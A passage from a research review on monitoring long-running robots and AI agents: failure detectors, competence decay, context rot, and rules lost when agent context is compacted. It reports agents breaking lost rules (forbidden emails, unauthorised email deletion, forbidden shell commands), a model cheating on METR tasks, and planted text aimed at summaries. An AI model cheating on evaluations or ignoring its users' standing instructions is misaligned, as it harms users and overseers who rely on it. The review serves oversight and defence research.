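Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* vary the threshold with the time since the attempt began, because scores normally rise and fall at different stages of a task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its real tasks varied too much in length for a time-based one. An agent on a weeks-long job would have the same difficulty.

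### Detection rates and lead times

On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. STAC alone detected eight of the failures. Because there were only ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for Sentinel's detection rate is wide, from 69% to 100%. Agia and colleagues state that their method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

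Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so guessing would give 50%. These figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, so an operator who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. *SAFE* reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

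The AUROC for *SAFE* uses the highest score in each complete attempt, so it does not show whether the score rose before the mistake. The length of attempts can also inflate an AUROC. STAC and one version of *SAFE* use scores that add up over time. If attempts end as soon as the robot succeeds but otherwise continue until time runs out, these scores can look accurate simply because failed attempts last longer.

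Average detection times can mislead too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get an early average by flagging every attempt immediately, or by flagging very few. *FailureSpot* (2026), which scores each moment of an attempt separately, compares its average alarm time with the average time failures began. Even if the two averages match, half the alarms may come too late.

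A stricter test compares the time of each alarm with the time of the mistake in the same attempt. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model mark when the mistake happened in videos of failed attempts. They trained their own detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happened before the mistake, and counted a failure as detected early if the alarm came no later than the mistake. The table gives the average share of failures detected early as the false alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. An alarm that goes off at random at the start of attempts would score 20%.

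| Detector | Familiar tasks, simulated | New tasks, simulated | New skills, simulated | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9% | 40.2% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 64.6% | 40.4% | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| STAC | 21.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | not tested |
| *FailureSpot* | 26.3% | 20.4% | 19.6% | not tested |

The two detectors that read the policy's internal activity give early warning on familiar simulated tasks. They lose much of that advantage on new tasks, and on a new task with a real robot, both are only slightly better than random alarms.

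These figures do not show how many seconds of warning the alarm gives, because an alarm at the moment of the mistake counts as early. In one of the simulations, the policy chose new movements every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one step ahead gives the robot time to pause but does not give a person time to take over. Even a driver in an automated car gets several seconds. Podolinsky and colleagues used the alarm to pause the robot and nudge its arm towards the target. This rescued the task in the examples they show, but they did not measure how often it works.

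### Changed conditions and months of wear

A conformal threshold is reliable only while conditions resemble those of the calibration attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their calibration on 14 different divisions of the simulated data, with false alarm targets of up to 50%. Their procedure also requires a minimum rate of early detection, and it sets no threshold when it cannot support both targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, depending on the target. When the procedure set a threshold, the false alarm rate on new tasks stayed within the target in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the older methods.

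*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures flagged with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41 with one policy. Declaring every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of them failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

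Xu and colleagues came closest to testing a sensor fault. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through each attempt, as if someone had bumped it, and detectors with thresholds set on normal attempts still worked well. On real robots, however, most detectors with thresholds set this way flagged most attempts, including successful ones, when the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. Some of those alarms may have been useful, since the successful attempts were often slow or jerky.

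Setting new thresholds based on successful attempts in the changed conditions improved the results. But when a sensor is wearing out, regular recalibration could hide the drift, as any frequently updated baseline can.

The tests of these detectors use short attempts at single tasks, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) includes a maximum task length in its definition of monitoring. A lens that has become dirty over six months is equally dirty at the start and end of such an attempt, so the score does not reflect any change during the attempt. The drift would appear, if at all, in a comparison of attempts made months apart.

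An operator could make that comparison by keeping the original alarm threshold and counting how many successful attempts set off an alarm. If that share rises from 5% to 10%, a CUSUM with a threshold of 9.2 detects the change after about 445 attempts, or just over two days at 200 a day. New objects or lighting could also raise the share, so the robot should repeat one task with the same objects in the same positions. None of these studies tried this method, which would work only if the score responds to wear before the robot starts to fail.

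## Experiments that lengthen an AI agent's task

Wear can take months to affect a robot, but an AI agent can take hundreds of steps in an hour, so researchers can look for competence decay by giving it longer and longer versions of the same task. If the steps stay equally hard and per-step reliability still falls, the cause must be something that changes during the run, such as the number of steps taken, the length of the context or the mistakes already in it. These normally grow together, so to separate their effects, an experiment has to vary one while holding the others fixed.

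### Counting steps

Mittal gave nine models synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. In three kinds of task, the model had to update account balances, follow one variable through a series of changes, or apply a series of edits to a short string. In a fourth, it had to use a tool to move along a hidden chain, and each call revealed only the next link. A program checked every answer, so no human or AI judge was needed.

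If an agent is equally reliable at every step, its success rate shrinks by the same factor with each added step, which is a geometric decline. Mittal compared this pattern with a straight-line decline and with a sudden drop at some critical length. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the other eight showed a sudden drop.

A curve can beat two alternatives and still fit badly. Under the geometric law, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at 8 steps. The table makes that comparison for five of the models on the tool task:

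| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

All the rates for this task are multiples of 1/15, which suggests about 15 runs for each. Two successes in 15 give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%, so DeepSeek-V3's shortfall and the unexpected rise for Qwen2.5-7B could be chance. Constant reliability is unlikely to explain how far Qwen2.5-72B fell. A rising hazard would produce such a drop, but so would any fixed limit in the harness if the runs reached it between the eighth and sixteenth steps.

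Mittal's main evidence for a rising hazard is the fall in per-step accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44 over a long run, but errors carried forward from earlier steps could explain the whole fall. If every run had the same constant hazard and no agent recovered, an average of 0.58 in the first third would drop to about 0.05 in the last third. The observed fall is much smaller, so either some agents recovered or the runs differed widely in difficulty.

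The paper's projections for longer tasks do not follow from its own law. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02. A success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90, and 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986, so no single value gives both. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce such figures, but the result would depend mainly on how many easy combinations the study included. These projections are therefore not a sound basis for deciding how long an agent may run.

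Mittal also varied the context in the three tasks without tools. Normally the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole history. In a second condition it saw only recent turns and the state it had carried forward, and in a third it received all the instructions at once. With each doubling of the number of steps, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.44 in the normal condition, by 0.69 with the shortened history and by 0.40 with a single prompt. One doubling would therefore reduce a 50% success rate to 39%, 33% and 40% respectively. The geometric law would give 25%, so success in the pooled results falls more slowly than the law predicts, probably because the results mix very different models and tasks.

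A shorter context made the decline steeper, but this does not establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps causes the decline and context length does not. Shortening the history also removed information, so the model could no longer check its carried state against earlier turns. And 32 short instructions fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the experiment did not test what happens at 100,000 tokens. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the smallest has only 1.2 billion parameters. The experiment does show that cutting context can do harm when later steps depend on what was cut.

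### Half-lives and task lengths

Ord's half-life model also assumes a constant hazard, but measures task length in human working time instead of steps. It uses the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs to complete a task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. If the hazard is constant, the 50% time horizon determines the success rate at every other task length. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks.

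The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached this length, about a working week, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November.

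Figures for individual models are less certain than the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure it in June. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

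The shape of the curve matters even more to an operator who needs high reliability. Ord replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard varies as *t*^(*k*−1) and falls over time if *k* is below 1. He found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes under a constant hazard. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

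Part of the curve's shape may come from measuring task length in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. An agent would therefore seem to have a very low hazard between 2 and 30 minutes, even if its reliability had not changed.

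None of these horizons can be used to predict when a running agent will become unreliable. METR points out that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's running time can also include idle time, such as three weeks spent waiting for parts to arrive, which doesn't make its task more difficult.

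The results also depend heavily on which task the agent gets. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on less than 2% of them, rather than a third. An operator would therefore learn more from trying the agent on similar work beforehand than from a timer.

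### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of task length. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

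The researchers then rewrote the conversation before turn 100 so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When the history was entirely correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Smaller models got worse, while models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 for both small and large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model tends to continue a text as it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

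Larger models were still less accurate after a history of wrong answers, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have helped them treat each turn separately. Models without this training still got worse as errors accumulated, even when they wrote out their reasoning.

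Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six. A constant error rate of about one in 10,000 additions would produce GPT-5's result. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Sinha and colleagues tested resistance to self-conditioning in only one family of reasoning models, on a task where the next addition didn't depend on how the model had reached the current total. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including an online shopping test. An agent that has ordered the wrong part has to notice the mistake and deal with it, which it may not do if it ignores its past actions.

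A mistake can also persist without making new mistakes more likely. Serval's ledger task included a counter that the model had to increase by one with every record. At about step 100, Serval made one of the model's past counter values ten too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The scoring rule used by Sinha and colleagues would mark each of those later steps correct, because the model added one to the previous value. A monitor can detect this kind of error, called state drift, only by comparing the counter with the real number of records. When Serval supplied the true count before every record, the counter returned to the correct value within two steps in all 20 runs.

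### Long contexts

A long context can reduce accuracy even if it contains no mistakes, an effect known as context rot. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks.

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, extended such tests to agents. In one task, the agent has to collect exam dates from a course website and a set of emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the researchers add more courses and emails, so the information grows from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000. At each size they ran 15 tasks in five versions. The table sets two models' success rates beside those of an imaginary agent with a constant 6% risk of failure for every 8,000 tokens:

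| Size of environment (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Constant 6% risk | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96% | 94% | 72% |
| 16,000 | 84% | 88% | 71% |
| 32,000 | 84% | 78% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| 96,000 | 45% | 48% | 44% |
| 128,000 | 34% | 37% | 39% |
| 256,000 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Claude's fall from 96% to 15% may not reflect a loss of competence, because a larger environment gives the agent more to read and more to get right. The constant risk matches Claude's results to within sampling error, so an agent whose competence never declined could have produced them. GPT-5.2's results decline more slowly than any constant risk would allow, probably because it fails some of the tasks at every size and others only when they are large.

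The agents' behaviour is better evidence of a change. Most agents made more tool calls as the environment grew to about 96,000 tokens, but beyond that size the number of calls levelled off even though there was more to read. Models that retrieved more information tended to succeed more often, so stopping early probably caused some of the failures.

Agents that search the web also stop too early. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5. In longer runs, the agents more often gave up or offered a wrong answer they described as uncertain, well before their context was full. They did so even on some questions they usually answered correctly.

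Hard questions lead to both long runs and failures, so the link between length and failure does not by itself show that length does harm. Xia and colleagues had another model label the steps in which the agent was struggling, meaning it repeated failed attempts or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps generally ended without a firm answer more often. Longer runs also generally did so more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps. Both length and struggling therefore seem to matter, although the questions within each group may still differ in difficulty.

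Experiments that change the context give firmer evidence. Xia and colleagues had the harness keep the last three turns in full and delete older tool results. Average accuracy over three sets of questions rose from 54% to 60% for Qwen3.5, and from 52% to 60% for GLM-4.7. Telling the agents to continue after they had given up, with their context unchanged, lowered the rate of these failures by less than half a percentage point. Some of the gain from deleting older results came from extra work, since Qwen3.5 made an average of 41 tool calls instead of 22 on one set of questions.

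Models differ greatly in how well they handle long contexts. In *FronTalk* (2026), where models write web pages over several rounds of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's results dropped sharply in later rounds and improved when the researchers limited its context, even to 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts fairly well. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok 4.1 kept its score above 50 with contexts of up to 2 million tokens, while the scores of open models fell nearly to zero by 1 million. A context limit that suits one model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for the model that replaces it.

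### Which signals follow from each explanation

Mittal found that less context makes agents worse, and Xia and colleagues found that it makes them better. Both can be right, because the tasks need different things from the past. An agent that keeps a ledger needs every earlier transaction or a correct balance, whereas an agent that searches the web can usually forget a page that contained nothing useful. (Compaction carries the further risk that the summary drops a rule.)

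The content of the context can matter more than its length. Serval put irrelevant text before each record, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, compared with none without the text, although the context never exceeded about 24,000 tokens. Useful text also did damage. A list of the codes already seen halved the hazard of errors in recognising repeats, but it made the counter fail in every run, and sooner than the irrelevant text did. Serval used a small model without reasoning, so stronger models may be less fragile. Even so, an operator who adds reminders to an agent's context should test all its abilities, not just the one the reminders are meant to help.

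Researchers can test whether an agent's old context is doing harm by running a fresh copy, with the agent's current state carried over, alongside the original. A third version that keeps the old context but corrects the mistakes in it would show how much of the harm comes from those mistakes and how much from the context's length.

If errors merely accumulate at a constant rate, a monitor should count the steps since someone last verified the work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 39% chance of making at least one error in 50 unchecked steps, so the count can trigger an inspection even though the agent's competence hasn't declined.

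If length is the cause, the monitor should track the number of tokens in the context. The harness can count them exactly and forecast when they will pass a limit, so operators can choose how far ahead to be warned. Operators have to set the limit by testing the same model on similar work. Comparing how much the agent has read with how much there is to read would also help, since agents in large environments stopped exploring too soon.

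If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the monitor should look for the first one. Mittal's agents typically made their first mistake about a third of the way through a run, so a monitor that recognised it immediately would leave most of the run in which to intervene. Failed tool calls are easy to count, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes logs of long programming sessions in which agents increasingly repeated calls that had already failed and reread files they had already processed. The remedy is to correct the mistakes or remove them from the context, since telling the agent to be more careful does neither.

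Signs of struggle are not necessarily better triggers than a simple count of tokens or turns. Xia and colleagues had the harness summarise the context when the agent was struggling in half of its last ten turns, which required a second model to read every step. They compared this with summarising at a fixed number of tokens or every ten turns. Qwen3.5's average accuracy was 59.3% with the struggle trigger, 59.3% with the token trigger and 60.7% with the turn trigger. GLM-4.7's was 60.3%, 60.4% and 58.2%, respectively.

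## Experiments on summarising an agent's context

Compaction changes an agent's context more drastically than deleting old tool results, because a model rewrites the whole history, including the user's instructions.

### From trigger to resumption

AWS's guide *Compaction* describes how the feature works with Anthropic's models. When the context passes a set number of tokens, the service has the model summarise the conversation, stores the summary in a separate block and lets the model continue from there. On later requests, it discards every message before that block. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction usually starts when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the text a model can accept.

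Suppose the purchasing manager tells the stock-ordering agent in its first week never to use a certain supplier without approval. Two weeks later, a summary lists the open orders and next steps but omits this rule. The agent can correct an error in the list of orders by checking the supplier's database, but it has nowhere to look up the missing rule and no reason to try.

Whether a rule survives compaction can depend on where it is stored. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic advises putting any rule that must survive compaction in the main file.

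Training may not correct the problem. *RECAP* (2026) points out that when developers train a model to compact its own context, the final reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded. A summary that omits a rule can earn full reward if the agent finishes the task anyway.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much saved work helps an agent recover. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent had to finish with no more actions than the original run. In programming tasks, where finished work stays in the files, 64% of runs succeeded after an early summary and 86% after a late one. In web searches, where the evidence exists only in the conversation, success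 fell from 53% after an early summary to 35% after a late one. Even without a summary, the agent finished 72% of the programming tasks from the three-quarter point, compared with 16% when it started from the original files.

Across all tasks, 57% of runs succeeded on average, and 68.5% succeeded with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Compaction probably did not cause every failure, because the agent had no spare actions and a run that took a slightly longer route could have failed even with its full history.

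### Level scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues gave agents more opportunity to recover. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on three kinds of long task, which were reproducing the results of a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its executable and documentation (ProgramBench), and training a small language model within ten hours (PostTrainBench). They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, both averaged two or fewer.

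Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept about a million tokens, scored nearly the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which accepts 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to show an effect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted its context. Each PaperBench score comes from about six runs (three papers, two runs each), so a modest loss in the stronger models could have gone unnoticed.

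The researchers also tried other ways of compacting the context, but none clearly beat having the agent summarise its own work. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't help. Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6, but they cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43. An operator who changes either the agent or the summariser should therefore test the new pair.

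ProgramBench forbids the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires it to write original code. These three rules appear once, in the first message. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, yet an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. An AI judge counted the missing rules, and its counts agreed closely with one researcher's reading of 110 summaries.

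Part of the rise comes from a change in which models contribute to the average. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted only about five times per run at the lowest threshold, so most of the later summaries come from the two GPT models, which omit more rules:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
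| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Repeated summarising also loses rules, because the model writes each summary from the previous one and a dropped rule is not restored. GPT-5.4's task scores stayed level across the thresholds even though its summaries left out more than half the rules.

Summaries kept more of the instructions that real users gave. In 44 programming sessions between people and Claude Code, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted 6% of the specifications of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. The agent can often recover a specification from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't record an instruction to pause for review between phases.

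A loss of 19% per summary compounds over a long job. If every summary had the same 81% chance of keeping a rule, only 12% of rules would survive ten summaries. The true figure may be higher, since a rule that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% of the instructions survived in the summaries and other shortened versions. Most of the summarisers were open models, and the researchers built many of the conversations by joining separate sessions on similar topics, which may have made the rule look like part of an earlier task. Even so, no method kept more than 29% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks.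 Again, instructions about how to work survived least often. Stating a rule firmly or placing it near the end of the conversation usually helped, but did not make it survive reliably.

### Whether agents break the missing rules

An agent that has lost a rule may never receive a request that would lead it to break the rule, so every test in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) included one. The agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did some ordinary work, and finally received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the action the agent chose. The study covered 1,323 episodes with seven models, 189 in each condition.

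With the full conversation in context, no agent broke the rule. After one compaction, 30% broke it, compared with 47% of agents that had never been given the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. In a check of five models, agents broke the rule in 0% of episodes when the summary included the rule and in 38% when it did not. Those figures include episodes with text planted to influence the summary, but 81 episodes of ordinary compaction gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%.

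Chen also tested whether the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout a conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not make it fail. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% when the same summary included it. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of tests, compared with 7% when GLM-5.1 wrote its own. Its low failure rate therefore depended on how well it summarised, and testing it with its full context would not have revealed the danger.

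Tests of an agent's general caution could miss the problem too. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse without being told to, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

Wang and colleagues recreated the OpenClaw inbox incident with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. They gave it the same instruction to suggest deletions and wait, and it deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they prompted it to continue without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary no longer contained the instruction. In the other two, the agent deleted emails even though the summary still contained it, so some agents may have taken the prompt to continue as permission.

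The table compares how often agents broke rules that their summaries had kept or left out. The figures from Salle and colleagues cover only user constraints that came up again, and only ProgramBench runs with no violation before the first compaction:

| Test | Rule in the summary | Rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, ordinary compaction | 0% of 18 | 40% of 63 |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 8% of 25 | 37% of 75 |
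| Salle and colleagues, user sessions | 19% of 137 | 29% of 24 |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 0.3% of 1,040 | 0.6% of 3,940 |

The difference is in the same direction in all four tests, but in the last two it could easily be due to chance. The overall rates differ so much mainly because the agent had reason to break the rule more often in some tests than in others. Chen's final request always called for breaking it, whereas half of the constraints missing from users' sessions never came up again. On ProgramBench, each case covers one rule until the next compaction, and most agents went that long without trying to use the internet.

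Salle and colleagues also rescored their runs, giving zero to any that had broken a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task however often the agent had compacted its context. The rescored average fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. A monitor relying on the ordinary score would have missed the violations. The comparison doesn't show that compaction caused them, because longer runs have both more compactions and more time in which to break a rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 committed most of its violations before its first compaction.

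### Restating the rules

The harness can keep a copy of each rule outside the conversation and add the exact wording after every summary, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models, using about 47 tokens each time. With no violations in 189 episodes, the true rate is probably below 2%. The agents also carried out 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so the reminder did not make them refuse legitimate work.

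Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and list any rule the agent had to keep following. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules. When the researchers added it to the summary, the agent chose the permitted option in 93 to 96% of two-choice questions, up from about 54%. Telling the summariser to preserve the rules worked less well, as it kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

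*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rules disappear because a model rewrites the context, not because the context gets shorter. Chen's results only partly support this. Discarding the oldest messages without rewriting anything led to violations in 38% of episodes, more than summarising did. A method that always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, led to none, so shortening is safe only if it leaves the rule's text in place.

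An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, so the reminder contradicted what the agent took to be its task. A harness that restates a rule should therefore also check that the summary describes the task correctly.

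*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) tested restating facts over a much longer series of summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten made-up facts once and then audited 64 files in Claude Code. All ten facts were missing from 106 of the run's 108 summaries, including the first. In a second run, the harness supplied the facts again after each of 138 compactions. They reached the model's context every time, although 85 of the summaries still contained none of them.

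In that second run, nothing protected the audit plan, which existed only in the conversation, and the agent gradually replaced it with an invented one. It announced a "Phase 52" covering files 203 to 206, although the job had sixteen phases and 64 files, and later summaries repeated the error. Both agents also used shell commands, although every new set of instructions forbade them. These results come from a small model with one run per condition, so they are examples and cannot establish how often such failures occur.

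### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

After each compaction, the harness can compare the summary with a list of standing instructions and restore any that are missing before the agent takes another step. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) requires a copy of every constraint to remain after compaction, but allows the summary to merge preferences and discard past events, so the check can ignore most of what compaction removes. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes options that suit this check, including pausing after the summary and keeping recent messages word for word.

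The check has to test for the rules themselves, because a summary's description of its own contents may be wrong. In a pilot by Saha, one summary included the claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but it contained none of them. Asking the model specific questions can work better. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model lost 12 of 20 sampled facts after heavy compaction. When asked about each lost fact, it reported the loss instead of inventing an answer.

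When a summary omits a rule, it is usually better to add the rule back automatically than to alert a person. On ProgramBench, an alarm for any missing rule would have sounded after 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's compactions and 99% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, but the agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases. Adding the rule back takes a few dozen tokens and no human attention, so a high false alarm rate matters little. Interrupting a person makes sense only if the rule guards against serious harm and the harness cannot restore it.

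Summary errors that affect the task itself need a different check, because no list of required facts exists in advance. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue with its full context while another process writes the summary. The agent takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready, and a judge then compares the summary with those steps. If, for example, the agent has just searched for a person whom the summary omits, the judge rejects the summary and the system repairs it.

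With two small open models, this raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge saved time but did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the judge's check. The judge rejected 1 to 3.5% of summaries in web searches and 5.4 to 8.5% in programming. These rates don't show how many rejected summaries were sound.

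Slipstream also found that when a summary misled an agent, the first visible error came at the very next step in 97% of web searches and 60% of programming tasks. A monitor that looks only for strange behaviour will therefore often detect it only as the harm begins. Checking the summary first gives warning before the agent acts on it. But the few steps that Slipstream examines may not involve a particular rule. If the stock-ordering agent spends those steps comparing prices, the judge could easily overlook that the summary has left out a rule about approval.

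OpenAI encrypts the summaries its service produces and describes them as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator cannot read them but can still restate every rule after each compaction. To test compliance, the operator could give a copy of the agent the same compacted context and simulated tools, then ask it to do something the rules forbid. Passing one test is weak evidence that the agent still has the rule, because agents in Chen's study often behaved correctly without it. If an agent that has lost a rule breaks it 40% of the time, five independent tests have a 92% chance of detecting the loss.

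## Long trials in which an agent's state carries over

Compaction changes an agent's context, but the agent's work also has results outside it, such as notes, code and purchased stock. In trials that run for many tasks or simulated months, an early mistake stored in a file or database can therefore affect the agent's work long after it has left the context.

### The simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, and tell a second agent when to stock the machine or collect the cash. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep unlimited notes. Each model had five runs. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

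Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that broke down, although the individual steps were simple and stayed much the same throughout.

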